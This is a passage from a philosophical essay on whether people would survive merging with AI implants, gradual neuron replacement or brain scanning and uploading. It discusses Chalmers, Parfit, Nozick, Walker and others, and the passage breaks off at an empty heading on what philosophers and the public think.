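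The third premise is harder to avoid. Some transhumanists hope that a superintelligence will work out which procedures people survive. Weir replies that more computing power can't help if identity doesn't follow from any physical or psychological facts, because an AI would then need evidence about something like the movement of souls. He concludes that both views favour enhancements that change people as little as possible.

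### Memory, judgement and motives

Suppose the student, now a doctor of 50, asks an aligned superintelligence for an implant that can do more and more of her thinking. In the first year, the implant takes over her memory. It stores what she learns, and when she tries to recall a fact or a face, the implant supplies it and she feels as if she had remembered it. In the second year, it takes over her judgement. It weighs the evidence about patients, friends and elections, and its conclusions feel like her own. In the third year, it takes over her motives. At her request, it works out which desires would make her life go best and gives her those desires. She stops wanting to play the cello or phone her sister, and starts wanting other things.

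She survives the first year on nearly any view of personal identity. If the device failed, she would be like a patient with amnesia, who has lost a great deal but is still there.

By the end of the second year she may have lost control of her life. She would still exist, since she would still taste her coffee and worry about her patients. She is still making decisions if she can follow the reasons for the device's recommendations and sometimes reject them for reasons of her own. If she can't, she is merely assenting, even if the device makes her feel that she agrees.

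The third year is hardest to judge. On the organism and brain views she survives, because her body and brain are still alive. On a psychological view, the speed of the change could decide whether she survives. Parfit counted two days as strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct mental links as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. Suppose the device eventually replaces 90% of her links. If it does this in one night, only a tenth remain and the chain of strong connections breaks. If it replaces 1% of the remaining old links each night, 99% survive every night and the chain holds, although after 230 nights only about a tenth of the original links are left. Her survival would then depend on the schedule, even if the woman at the end was exactly the same.

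A defender of merging can reply that people change just as much by growing up, and nobody thinks that kills them. The comparison works well if the doctor can question each change as it happens, as a teenager can argue with her parents and decide they were right about some things. It works less well if the device also changes the standards the doctor would use to object. Parents shape their children's standards too, but they can't adjust them every night, and children usually get the chance to rebel.

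Another reply is that minds already include tools. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything important in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as other people recall it. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind because he always has it with him, can use it easily, trusts it automatically and endorsed its contents at some point in the past. An implant could meet the first three conditions even better than a notebook.

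This makes the first year look harmless, but Otto wrote his notebook himself, and he doesn't use it to decide whether to go to the museum. The doctor never considered most of the information she gets from her implant. If she accepts its judgements as automatically as Otto accepts an address, she is treating a decision like a stored fact.

### Agreeing to become someone with other values

She did ask for the third year's changes, which seems to make them acceptable. But she can't ask the woman she will become, and that woman's approval would prove little, because the device gave her the desires behind it.

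A brain implant can alter the judgement a patient needs to decide whether to keep using it. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease who had electrodes deep in his brain. With the stimulation on, he could move, but he became manic and ran up debts. With it off, he was rational but bedridden. His doctors asked him to decide while it was off, because he was competent only then. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. The doctors could consult him free of the implant's effects because they could switch it off. A person who merged with AI might also want an off switch, and a regular date for using it. This would protect them only while enough of their original judgement remained to make the decision.

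### Depending on the supplier

A person who thinks with a device needs it to keep working. After running into financial trouble, the company Second Sight stopped supporting the eye implants of more than 350 blind people. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman whose implant warned her of epileptic seizures, told the researcher Frederic Gilbert and colleagues that she felt she had become one with it. When the company that made it ran out of money, she offered to buy the device but had to have it removed, and she grieved for it as a lost part of herself.

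If the student's judgement ran on a supplier's computers, the supplier could raise prices, change its terms or go bankrupt, and any of these would affect her as a brain injury might. An aligned superintelligence could maintain the implant for centuries, but only if it served her rather than the supplier. At a minimum, she would want the right to keep the device, repair it and move her data elsewhere.

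### Privacy of thought

Speech implants decode words that people try to say, and they can sometimes pick up words that people only think. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues reported in Cell that they could decode imagined sentences from four people's motor cortex with up to 74% accuracy. They also tested a safeguard that kept the system from decoding anything until the user thought a specific phrase, which the system recognised more than 98% of the time. This is encouraging, but the participants were cooperating, and the designers wanted to protect their privacy.

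Some governments have begun to regulate neural data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American headset maker, to delete its recordings of a former senator's brain activity. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws cover. Colorado's definition includes only data used, or intended to be used, to identify a person, so it leaves out much of what a company could do with data about a customer's moods. These laws deal mainly with data that companies take from the brain, and give less protection to someone whose implant changes what she thinks.

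### Religious objections

Christians often object to merging because they regard a person as a unity of body and soul. In 2002, the Vatican's International Theological Commission ruled out genetic engineering that aimed to create a superhuman with new spiritual powers, on the grounds that people cannot make the soul. The same reasoning would count against an implant meant to produce a higher kind of being, but not against one that helps a paralysed man send a message, which is ordinary medicine.

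Not all believers oppose enhancement. The philosopher Benedikt Paul Göcke defends a moderate form of it in the paper *Christian Cyborgs*. Weir notes that believers have an advantage over transhumanists. Both hope to reach a better world to come, but believers can rely on God to bring them there as the same people, while transhumanists must rely on a technology that can't detect whether it has succeeded.

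### People who stay biological

While people still compete for work, they may have little choice about merging. If half of a hospital's surgeons had implants that made them faster and safer, patients would ask for those surgeons, and the other half would have to get implants or find another job. If only the rich could afford implants, the first people to merge could use their advantage to stay ahead.

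An aligned superintelligence that did all the necessary work would remove most of this pressure and much of Musk's reason for merging, since nobody would need to keep pace with the machines to live well. People might still merge out of curiosity or to understand more mathematics, and their friends might follow to avoid losing them. Those who declined would need public decisions explained in language they could understand, services that didn't require an implant, and a vote that counted as much as anyone else's, as well as a share of the wealth.

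Disabled people already live in a world designed for people with other abilities. Many of them argue that stairs and narrow doors disable a wheelchair user as much as her legs do, and that society should change its buildings before it asks her to change her body. The same argument applies to a future in which an unmodified brain is a disadvantage. Disabled people also have their own priorities for technology. When Kim Anderson surveyed 681 people with spinal cord injuries in 2004, those with paralysed arms most often said that regaining the use of their arms and hands would most improve their lives. A company that sees disabled people mainly as the first customers on the way to superintelligence may neglect what they need.

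Many people with brain implants value them highly. MDLinx's *New neuro tech lets patients type, talk, and game* reports that RJ, a paralysed veteran in Neuralink's trial, said the company had "given me my purpose back". His favourite change was being able to turn on his own television. An unmodified person in a world run by superintelligence might likewise care more about doing a few things for herself than about keeping up.

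Arbaugh told Vance, "I just draw in resources and give nothing out." In a world where machines did everything better, everyone without an implant could say the same. Arbaugh's mother and stepfather had looked after him for eight years before he could move a cursor, so they evidently didn't think his life was pointless.

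## Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

A person who kept upgrading her implants might eventually have no biological brain left. Chalmers imagines this happening to a man called Dave. Silicon circuits replace 1% of his brain each month, so after 100 months, a little over eight years, it is entirely artificial. In the best-known version of this thought experiment, a tiny robot attaches itself to a neuron and learns how that neuron responds to the signals it receives. When the imitation is good enough, an artificial version takes over and the robot moves on to another neuron. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the robots would have to replace more than 300 every second to keep to Dave's schedule.

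Chalmers assumes that each circuit responds to every input exactly as the neurons it replaced would have. Dave's brain then keeps its functional organization (the pattern of causes and effects among its parts), and he talks and acts just as he would have without the procedure. This is a large assumption. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, mentions philosophers who suspect that only living cells could do a neuron's job exactly. If the laws of nature rule out an exact nonliving replacement, even a superintelligence couldn't carry out the procedure.

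Even if the procedure works, it raises the same questions as any upload about whether the man at the end is conscious and whether he is Dave. On the organism view of identity, he is still Dave, because the robots have replaced only one organ in a living animal. But if silicon can't support experience, Dave no longer feels anything.

### Would experience fade?

The best-known argument that Dave would stay conscious comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. ("Qualia" is the philosophers' word for what experiences feel like, such as the way red looks.) It runs roughly as follows:

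1. Suppose that Dave's silicon brain has no experiences, although it does everything his old brain did.
2. Then at some stage his experience either vanished all at once or faded gradually.
3. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron took him from full consciousness to none.
4. If it faded, there was a stage at which his experiences were faint but he sincerely believed they were vivid.
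5. Both of these are very hard to believe.
6. So a silicon brain that does everything the old one did is probably conscious.

Chalmers argues that it would be odd for experience to disappear suddenly when one crucial neuron is replaced with silicon. Switching back and forth between the neuron and its replacement would then turn a whole field of experience on and off. If engineers replaced the neuron a piece at a time, changing a few molecules would be enough to make the experience disappear. He thinks no known law of nature has a jump like that.

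He illustrates the fading case with Joe, a man with half his neurons replaced, who is at a basketball game with shouting fans, bright red and yellow uniforms and a throbbing headache. If Joe's experience has faded, he might see pale pink, hear a distant rumble and feel only a slight twinge. But he still exclaims at the bright uniforms and may complain about the noise. He can't notice that anything is wrong, because noticing would change what he thinks and says, and the circuits keep all of that the same. Unlike people who misjudge their experiences because they are distracted or confused, Joe is wrong about nearly everything he feels while paying attention and reasoning well.

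Chalmers offers this as a reason to find one view more plausible, not as a proof. He also predicts that most people will stop doubting once their friends and relatives have had part of their brains replaced and still behave normally. They probably will, but they won't have learned anything new, because both sides already agree that Joe would behave normally whether or not his experience had faded.

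The most doubtful step is the claim that nothing is wrong with Joe. The philosopher Ned Block, whose objection Mogensen reports, thinks something clearly is wrong, since the processes Joe uses to judge his own experience are misfiring. Chalmers answers that Joe's brain is working as well as Dave's because it does all the same things. Block replies that this assumes only function matters, which is what the argument was meant to show. A petrol gauge responds to the level of liquid in the tank, so it can be reliable in every car on the road and still read "full" when a tank is full of water. In the same way, people's judgements about their own experience may be reliable only in brains made of neurons.

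### Does the material matter?

Functionalists think that consciousness depends on functional organization, so a silicon brain can be conscious if its parts affect one another in the right way. John Searle objected that water pipes could have the right organization too, and he thought they would obviously feel nothing. Block made a similar objection with the population of China in place of the pipes. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange that 100 billion neurons should produce experience, and yet they do. If intuition would have given the wrong answer about brains, it is weak evidence that pipes can't be conscious.

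Searle also argued that simulating a thing doesn't produce it, since a simulated storm doesn't get the computer wet. Chalmers agrees about storms but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. They disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing. Searle's point has less force against gradual replacement than against a program running on a desktop computer, because the replacement parts do the physical work of the originals. A machine that filters a patient's blood is an artificial kidney, not a simulated one, and Dave's circuits move his arms. Searle's defenders have to say that neurons also produce experience and that the circuits don't.

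Some researchers have theories about what that job is. The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness to staying alive. A neuron has to keep itself alive while it processes signals, and on his view nobody can separate the two and transfer only the signal processing to a chip. According to integrated information theory, consciousness requires a particular physical causal structure, which ordinary computers lack. Dave's consciousness may therefore depend heavily on how engineers build his new brain. Billions of separate artificial neurons, wired together like the old ones, might preserve the structure. It would be less likely to survive if the robots sent all the processing by radio to a conventional computer, one of the methods Chalmers describes.

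Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, reject the replacement argument for a more radical reason. On their view, which they call biological idealism, consciousness is the basic reality and does not arise from matter. A living body is what an individual subject looks like from outside. To be a subject, a system has to produce and maintain itself, as cells do, and a chip from a factory doesn't. They would make an exception for a silicon creature that built and maintained itself, which they would count as a new form of life. So they think replacing Dave's neurons would remove the subject piece by piece. They predict that his thoughts would come to feel mechanical or foreign, until his experience ended and only "a speaking automaton" was left.

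They say this prediction is testable, because a patient who reported no change after a complete replacement would count against their view. But they also say the silicon brain would imitate conscious behaviour flawlessly, which would include what the patient reports. If so, their theory and Chalmers's predict the same report, and the patient's answer couldn't show which is right.

Their other evidence comes from artificial limbs. Between 90% and 98% of amputees feel a phantom limb, and one user compared wearing a prosthesis to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". This suggests that people don't automatically accept an artificial part as their own. But an ordinary prosthesis doesn't send the brain the signals that the lost arm sent, and its user can say that it feels wrong. Dave's circuits reproduce all the signals of the neurons they replace, so he would never say that anything felt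 wrong. Without their metaphysics, the evidence from artificial limbs gives little reason to expect his experience to fade.

Mogensen's solution doesn't require idealism. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and has to occur in brain tissue, much as water has to be H₂O. As silicon replaces Joe's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear whether it still counts as brain activity. Halfway through, there is no fact about whether Joe sees the bright uniforms, and he definitely doesn't see pale ones. It is indeterminate whether he is conscious at all, so he isn't a conscious man who is wrong about his experience. There is also no single neuron whose replacement clearly ends his consciousness.

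This avoids both of the outcomes that Chalmers finds incredible, but it requires borderline cases of feeling, like borderline cases of baldness. These are hard to imagine, since even the faintest feeling is a feeling. In the working paper *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Mogensen acknowledges that many philosophers, including Searle and Chalmers, think there are no such cases. He considers the assumption about whole-brain patterns an even greater weakness.

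The strongest functionalist reply is to ask all these critics what difference the living tissue makes. Chalmers knows of no difference in principle between neurons and silicon that would explain why only neurons can be conscious. The critics need a difference that is essential to experience but has no effect on anything Dave thinks, says or remembers once the circuits are in place. A person's experience could then completely stop matching their thoughts without their ever knowing. A critic can accept this and say that the two go together in ordinary brains, as a full tank and a full reading on the gauge do in ordinary cars. That position is consistent, but no patient's testimony could ever reveal the difference it relies on.

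Functionalism seems somewhat more plausible than the alternatives. But a patient couldn't check halfway through whether the replacement was working, because she would say she felt fine either way.

### Does any month end Dave's life?

Suppose that Dave does stay conscious. Chalmers argues that he also stays Dave:

1. The man at the end of each month is the same person as the man at the start of it, because replacing 1% of a brain with parts that do the same job doesn't turn one person into another.
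2. If A is B and B is C, then A is C.
3. So the man after 100 months is Dave.

Someone might reject the first step and say that Dave dies in a particular month, such as month 51. Chalmers would then divide that month's work into smaller steps, until the objector had to say that replacing one neuron killed Dave. If that were true, people might be dying without knowing it, because neurons die in everyone's brain.

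Chalmers strengthens the case by supposing that Dave stays awake during the replacement. If replacing a few neurons at a time never interrupts Dave's consciousness, a single stream of experience runs from the first day to the last. Chalmers thinks this is an extremely strong reason to say that Dave is the same person throughout.

Many harmless steps can still add up to a loss. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, my Mind, and I*, questions the assumptions behind uploading, and Danaher (2013), in *Can we upload our minds?*, explains Hauskeller's two counterexamples to the idea that a series of steps preserves something if each step seems to. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something else, but removing enough grains leaves no heap. Water that cools one degree at a time from 20 degrees looks much the same for 19 steps and then freezes. Dave might likewise seem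 unchanged for years and turn into someone else near the end.

Danaher accepts that a change isn't always safe just because it happens in small steps, but he thinks gradual brain replacement could be safe. The body replaces most of its cells over the years, and people survive that. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because many neurons are never replaced. Even so, he thinks a person would have to regard certain brain cells as almost magical to be sure that nothing could substitute for them.

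The counterexamples also depend on knowing that the end differs from the beginning. Everyone can see that one grain isn't a heap and that ice isn't liquid. But after 100 months, the man in Dave's chair has the same memories, plans and jokes, so nobody can see that Dave is gone. Hauskeller's examples therefore show that the step-by-step argument isn't a proof, but they don't give a reason to think Dave dies.

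### Parfit's spectrum

Derek Parfit looked for a series of cases whose two ends clearly differ. In what he called the physical spectrum, surgeons replace more and more of a person's cells while her mind stays the same. This is close to what happens to Dave over his 100 months. In the psychological spectrum, her body stays the same while someone else's memories replace hers. Parfit then combined the two spectra.

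In this thought experiment, surgeons could perform any one of 100 operations on the medical student. The first replaces 1% of her cells, and 1% of her memories and character, with material that matches Napoleon's. The second replaces 2%, and so on up to the last, which leaves nothing of her. She would plainly survive the first operation, but the last would in effect destroy her and build a copy of Napoleon. Each operation differs only slightly from the one before, so either a single percentage point separates life from death or there is no clear answer to whether she survives some of the operations in the middle.

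Parfit thought that in the middle cases the question "Is it still her?" was empty. Someone who knew exactly which cells and memories remained would already know everything there was to know, and answering the question would only mean choosing how to describe it. This is much harder to accept about a person than about a nation or a club, because the woman on the operating table wants to know whether she will wake up.

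If Parfit is right that survival can be indeterminate, someone who doubts gradual replacement can say that Dave's survival becomes indeterminate too. But the student loses her mind as well as her cells, while Dave keeps his whole mind. The comparison therefore counts against his survival only if the material of a brain matters in itself. On a psychological view it doesn't, so Dave is as much himself in month 100 as in month one.

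### Speeding it up

In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) dispute the common opinion that gradual replacement preserves a person while scan-and-copy kills her and makes a duplicate. They argue that if a person can survive a replacement that takes eight years, she can presumably survive one that takes seven. To make the comparison fair, they suppose that both methods produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom.

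Wiley and Koene link gradual replacement to scan-and-copy by imagining an instant replacement. Artificial neurons settle beside all of Dave's neurons and learn to imitate them, and then a master switch transfers the work to all of them at once. Scan-and-copy differs from this mainly in where the new brain is. It might be across the room, whereas the artificial neurons are 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres from the old ones. If distance mattered, either there would be a point at which moving the new brain slightly further away killed Dave, or there would be a range of distances at which he partly survived and a new person partly came into existence. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd and conclude that distance is irrelevant.

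They then compare instant replacement with slow replacement, which differs only in speed. Finishing in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons a second, and finishing in one day would take a million a second. Again they see no plausible speed at which Dave would start to die, and no way that a faster procedure could preserve less of him if the resulting brain is identical. If neither distance nor speed matters, people must judge slow replacement and scan-and-copy the same way.

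Wiley and Koene add that the tiny distances in a slow replacement add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres across all the neurons, so a few metres across a room should hardly matter. This is a poor argument, because nothing actually moves the summed distance. Their main argument doesn't need it, since they only have to show that no particular distance or speed is a believable boundary.

The argument doesn't settle whether Dave survives both procedures or neither. Wiley and Koene think he survives both, because they regard a mind as a pattern that different brains can share, just as different copies of a book contain the same story. They must then accept that Dave could survive the destruction of his brain if a machine built a matching one on another planet. They also have to explain what happens if the machine builds the new brain while the old one still works. They suggest that one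 person can branch into two.

### Why slowness might matter

Weber thinks Dave could survive the slow procedure but not the fast ones, and begins the argument with ordinary objects such as cars. If a garage replaces every part of a car over 20 years, the owner still has the same car, but if it scraps the car overnight and builds the same model from new parts, she has a different one. So people already believe the speed of replacement can matter.

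Weber's explanation is that a lasting object largely causes its own later states. A tree exists today in its present shape mainly because of what it was like yesterday. Philosophers call this immanent causation, meaning causation within a single object. A new part comes from outside, but after working alongside the others for a while, it belongs to the object and helps cause the object's later states.

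He illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part needs three units of time to become established. If a mechanic replaces one part per unit, then after ten units there are ten replacements, but seven of them are established. Only three parts out of 100 still count as new. Faster work leaves more new parts at the same moment:

| Parts replaced per unit of time | Share of original or established parts after ten units |
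|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 70% |

If the mechanic replaces all 100 parts at once, nothing remains of the old object for the new parts to join, so a different object takes its place. Weber argues that, in the same way, gradual replacement turns one brain from living tissue into silicon, while instant replacement and scan-and-copy destroy a brain and create a second one. If a person survives only as long as the brain that supports her mind does, she survives only gradual replacement.

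This answers Wiley and Koene's challenge to say what changes besides speed, but it doesn't show how slow the replacement must be. The three units are invented, and nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would take to become part of a brain. If it only has to exchange signals with its neighbours for a second or two, an afternoon's procedure might be as safe as an eight-year one. But if it has to help form memories over months, even 1% a month could be too fast.

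Weber admits that, on his view, there must be either an exact speed between the slow and the instant procedure at which Dave stops surviving or a range of speeds at which it is indeterminate whether he survives. He replies that the same choice already arises for cars and trees, so people have to accept it anyway. He must also accept that two patients could wake up with identical brains and memories, though one is the person who went to sleep and the other has existed for only a minute. A perfect replica of a Michelangelo statue isn't the one he carved either, so this isn't absurd. But few people care as much about being the original as they do about waking up, and Weber has to say that in this case they are the same thing.

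Chalmers is close to this position but less settled. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement and leans towards thinking they would survive instant replacement, though he would hesitate to try it. He thinks the best reply for someone who accepts only gradual replacement is that the partly replaced brains are needed to preserve the person's identity, much as a partly repaired ship preserves the ship's identity while its planks are replaced. He worries that the comparison may not hold, because whether it is still the same ship may be only a question about words, while whether Dave is still alive doesn't seem to be.

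### Doubting both

Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider agree with Wiley and Koene that the two procedures raise the same problems, but they draw the opposite conclusion and doubt that anyone would survive either one. Their argument starts from the view that a person is a thing with a location and mental properties. In a passage that Wiley and Koene quote, they ask how such a thing could get from a brain to a computer without crossing the space between, and call such motion "oddly discontinuous". If a person can't jump across a room, it is hard to see how she could make billions of tiny jumps from one cell to the next.

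Turner and Schneider (2020) raise a related doubt in *Could You Merge With AI?* by arguing that a person can't be a program, although people who expect to survive often compare the mind to one that can run on any machine. A person has a location, lives through time and makes things happen. A program is a list of instructions, and like an equation it does none of these things. This is a problem for Wiley and Koene, who say that minds have no location. It is less of a problem for Weber, who never says that Dave is a program. On his view, Dave depends on one physical brain whose material changes.

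Corabi and Schneider avoid having to explain how a person could be in two places at once. But if Dave doesn't survive, they must accept that he dies at some point in the 100 months, or gradually over them, while everyone who knows him, and Dave himself, believes he is in good health. They also need to explain why silicon kills him when food and water gradually replace much of the matter in everyone's brain without killing them. They could say that a living brain renews itself with the same kind of material, and that a factory part interrupts this. That is a real difference, but it is no more obvious that survival depends on it than that survival depends on the speed of replacement.

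Turner and Schneider advise people to choose biological enhancements instead of ones that replace the brain's material. An aligned superintelligence would make that advice easier to follow. If it could keep the student's brain healthy with living cells, she could have her extra centuries without relying on any of these theories. She would need silicon only for something cells can't do, such as think a thousand times faster. Even then, she could spread the change over 500 years to give each new part far more time to become established.

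## Scanning a brain and running the copy

Gradual replacement never produces more than one Dave, but a scan can. Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous in 1984 with a story about travelling to Mars by "teletransporter", which Walker (2011) quotes in *Personal Identity and Uploading*. A traveller presses a green button and loses consciousness. A scanner on Earth destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of all his cells, then sends the record by radio. Three minutes later it reaches a machine on Mars, which builds a matching brain and body out of new matter. The person who wakes up there remembers pressing the button.

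Several years and many trips later in Parfit's story, the traveller presses the button and nothing seems to happen. When he says the machine isn't working, the attendant hands him a card explaining that the new scanner records people without destroying them. His replica is already on Mars. The scanner has also damaged the traveller's heart, and he will die within a few days. The replica is healthy and promises to look after the traveller's wife and children and finish his book.

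Few people in the traveller's place would feel that they were about to survive. But this replica is just like the ones the machine made on earlier trips. If this one isn't the traveller, it is hard to see why the others were, unless it somehow mattered that those trips left no original behind on Earth.

### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers describes a similar case for uploading. A scanner records Dave's brain without harming it, and a computer runs the copy. Chalmers calls the man who gets up from the scanner BioDave and the upload DigiDave, and supposes that both are conscious. BioDave will naturally think that he is Dave, and that Dave's friends and possessions belong with him. This suggests a pessimistic argument:

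1. If the original survives the scan, DigiDave isn't Dave.
2. If DigiDave isn't Dave when the original survives, he isn't Dave when the scan destroys the original either.
3. So when a scan destroys the original, DigiDave isn't Dave, and Dave is dead.

The second premise is plausible because DigiDave could be exactly the same in both cases, and the only difference would be what happened to a body in another room. Diéguez (2022), in *Mind uploading and personal identity*, quotes the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, who calls the destruction of the old body a smokescreen that hides the difference between being exactly similar to someone and being that person.

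The optimistic argument starts from gradual replacement:

1. Dave survives if silicon circuits gradually replace his brain.
2. If he survives that, he also survives as DigiDave when a machine scans his brain, destroys it and runs the copy at once.
3. So Dave can survive a destructive scan.

Its second premise relies on the claim that speed makes no difference, which Weber rejects. Both arguments are valid and their conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of the four premises is false.

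The duplication problem challenges the optimistic view that DigiDave is Dave whether or not the original survives. If the original does survive, BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave. If both were Dave, they would be the same person. But an hour after the scan, BioDave may be eating soup while DigiDave explores a simulated beach, and either could die while the other lived on. One person can't be both alive and dead, so they can't both be Dave. The problem gets worse if the scan destroys Dave's brain and two identical computers run the copy, because then neither copy has a better claim than the other.

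### Parfit: identity isn't what matters

Parfit answered that people care about the wrong thing, and he argued for this with a surgical case. Some people live fairly normally with only one working hemisphere of the brain. Suppose the medical student's body is failing, and surgeons move one of her hemispheres into a new body and throw the other away. If she wakes up with her memories and character, she has apparently survived. Now suppose they put each hemisphere into a different new body, and two women wake up. The student can't be both of them, and there is no reason to say that she is one rather than the other, so strictly speaking she no longer exists.

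Parfit thought this couldn't be as bad as death. The student is related to each woman just as she was to the one woman in the single transplant, and it would be strange if a second successful operation made the first a disaster. He concluded that psychological continuity and connectedness are what matter in survival, even without identity. On this view, Dave could have what matters in survival through both BioDave and DigiDave. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply, though he finds it awkward to say which of the two should keep Dave's rights.

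It also makes ordinary life seem less secure. If being replaced by a replica is about as good as surviving, then living until tomorrow is little better than being replaced. Diéguez reports that the argument has not convinced many philosophers. Walker notes that even Parfit admitted he still had some doubt that he would survive teletransportation.

The scan also differs from the double transplant because DigiDave has none of Dave's living brain, while each woman has half of the student's. Someone could agree with Parfit that identity isn't what matters and still think that what does matter requires the old brain to keep working.

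### The closest continuer

The philosopher Robert Nozick kept the notion of identity but denied that it depends only on the two people being compared. He held that Dave is whoever continues him most closely, as long as that person continues him closely enough and nobody else does so equally closely. While BioDave exists, he is the closest continuer, because he has Dave's body as well as his mind. If the scan destroys the body, DigiDave is the closest continuer and Dave survives as him. Nozick's view contradicts the second premise of the pessimistic argument, and it fits how many people react to the two versions of the Mars story.

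The problem is that Dave's life can depend on events that don't touch him. Suppose a scan destroys his brain and technicians plan to start two copies at noon. If both start, they tie, and Dave is dead. If a fuse blows in one computer, Dave wakes up in the other, even though nothing inside the working computer is different. Being alive doesn't seem to depend on other people in the way that being the tallest man in the world does.

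### Branching

Michael Cerullo proposes that identity can branch. On his theory, consciousness continues wherever the psychological structure does, so after a harmless scan Dave's consciousness continues in both the brain and the computer. A fuse in another room can't affect this. But BioDave and DigiDave are still two people, so a defender must either give up the rule that things identical to the same thing are identical to each other, or admit that "continues as" doesn't mean "is identical to", which brings the view close to Parfit's.

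To keep the rule, David Lewis suggested that two people were there all along and shared a single body until the split, as two roads can share a stretch before they divide. The drawback is that the number of people eating Dave's breakfast then depends on whether he is scanned that afternoon.

Branching also gives Dave little guidance about what to expect. Neither man will experience waking up in both places. If BioDave later falls ill, he will be in the position of Parfit's traveller with the damaged heart. He can be glad that another branch of Dave will carry on, but he will still go through the illness himself.

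### Persons as types

Walker thinks the duplication problem comes from confusing two meanings of "same". There are many copies of *Hamlet* but only one play. Philosophers call each copy a token and the play a type. Shakespeare's manuscript disappeared long ago, yet people still read the play, and nobody asks which paperback is the real *Hamlet*. If people are like plays, BioDave and DigiDave are different tokens of one type, and Dave survives as a type as long as at least one token exists.

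He supports this with a thought experiment about a stroke. Aliens who can see the future tell the student that a stroke tonight will wipe out many of her memories and much of her intelligence. They can't prevent it, but they can make a replica of her with healthy arteries. Only one of the two may live, and she must choose for purely selfish reasons. Most people Walker has asked would save the replica, because it would keep more of what is important about them. But they might care about the replica as they would about an heir, without expecting to survive as it. A better test might be whether the student would dread an operation that the replica was going to have without anaesthetic.

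In another of Walker's stories, scientists discover that aliens replace everyone's body with a perfect replica each night, to protect people from deadly radiation. Hardly anyone who learned this would conclude that they were one day old and had no children to look after. Walker takes this as evidence that people don't really think survival requires keeping the same body, and that they fear the teletransporter mainly because it is unfamiliar. Someone could reply that parents would keep feeding their children whatever the truth about identity was.

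Walker also offers a legal argument as a tie-breaker. If the law treated every replica as a new person, a murderer could step into a replicator after the crime and the man who stepped out would be innocent. This is a good reason for courts to hold replicas responsible, but it is weaker evidence that a replica is the same person, because the law also treats companies as persons when that is useful.

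Walker admits that the death of a token is a loss. He thinks this is why people wouldn't use a teletransporter just to avoid three weeks in a spaceship, but might accept a replica to avoid the stroke. Uploading might likewise be worth the loss if it brought a far longer life. Diéguez doubts that preserving the type preserves enough of a person to make uploading desirable. He seems right to worry, because when the student asks whether she will wake up after the scan, she is asking about a token, since a type can't wake up.

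Danaher explains a similar objection from Hauskeller. If two people were so absorbed in the same novel that their streams of thought matched exactly, they would still seem to be two people. So two minds can apparently share every thought without being one mind. A defender of the type view could insist that they are one person for as long as their thoughts match. Danaher suspects that nobody could ever find out who was right.

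### Can a person travel by fax?

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that anyone who believes in uploading has to accept something like the type view. As a child, he couldn't understand how his father's fax machine sent a sheet of paper down a telephone line, or why the sheet was still there afterwards. The machine actually sends instructions, which a second machine uses to mark a different sheet. His argument about minds runs roughly as follows:

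1. Uploading transmits information and no physical object.
2. A thing can travel in this way only if it is itself information, which is an abstract object that can exist in many places at once.
3. So a mind can be uploaded only if it is an abstract object.

Goldwater thinks that all the leading theories of identity imply that the student would not survive as an upload. A novel survives the burning of its manuscript if someone has scanned it, but a scan of a burned painting is only a picture of it. On these theories, he thinks, the student is like the painting. This is obvious if she is an organism or a soul. He thinks it is also true on theories based on memory, which usually assume that only one person can own a particular set of memories. Moving a brain into another body moves the memories along with the thing that stores them, whereas uploading copies only their contents.

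Goldwater also rejects the optimistic argument. Replacing the fibres of a sheet of paper one by one, however quickly, does not fax it anywhere. Likewise, what Chalmers calls gradual uploading only replaces parts, so Dave's survival of it gives no reason to think he would survive a scan.

Goldwater says that uploading can work only if minds are abstract objects, but doesn't say that they are. Parfit objected that it would be inappropriate to love a type as one loves a person, and the philosopher Eric Olson objected that abstract objects don't do anything. Goldwater suggests in reply that people love symphonies, that authors revise novels, and that a person's current body could act on her behalf.

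The second step of his argument is open to doubt. On a psychological-continuity view, nothing has to travel from the brain to the computer. DigiDave only needs mental states that Dave's earlier ones caused in the right way, and perhaps a scan is a right way. But then any number of copies would qualify, so the defender of uploading would face the duplication problem again and have to choose one of the other answers.

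### Animals and souls

On the organism view, scanning the student's brain can't move her into a computer, just as emailing an X-ray of her leg can't move the leg. If the scan is harmless, she goes home afterward. If it destroys her body, she dies, even though a machine with her memories starts running elsewhere.

People who believe in souls could accept uploading in principle. Diéguez points out that if a body can have a soul, perhaps a machine can too, and it might be the same soul. But Walker notes that a brain scan might miss the soul. Nothing in the procedure would transfer the soul along with the data, and if ten computers ran the copy, at most one could have the person's soul.

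Diéguez compares seven accounts of identity and concludes that uploading would mean death on most philosophical views, and that survival is doubtful even on most of the more favourable ones. *Personal Ontology* (2024) similarly argues that, whatever people are now, copying their mental states seems unlikely to move them into a computer. Wang (2026) argues that if the upload isn't conscious, there is no point in its continuing, and if it is, the consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me". The second half of this argument assumes that the upload isn't the original person, which an optimist denies.

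Taveira (2025) defends uploading in *From Carbon to Silicon*. She imagines a patient dying after a car crash who can have either a scan or a dangerous brain transplant, and argues for the scan because it preserves psychological continuity. A successful transplant would preserve psychological continuity too, along with the brain, so her argument is strongest if the transplant is likely to fail.

### What philosophers and the public think

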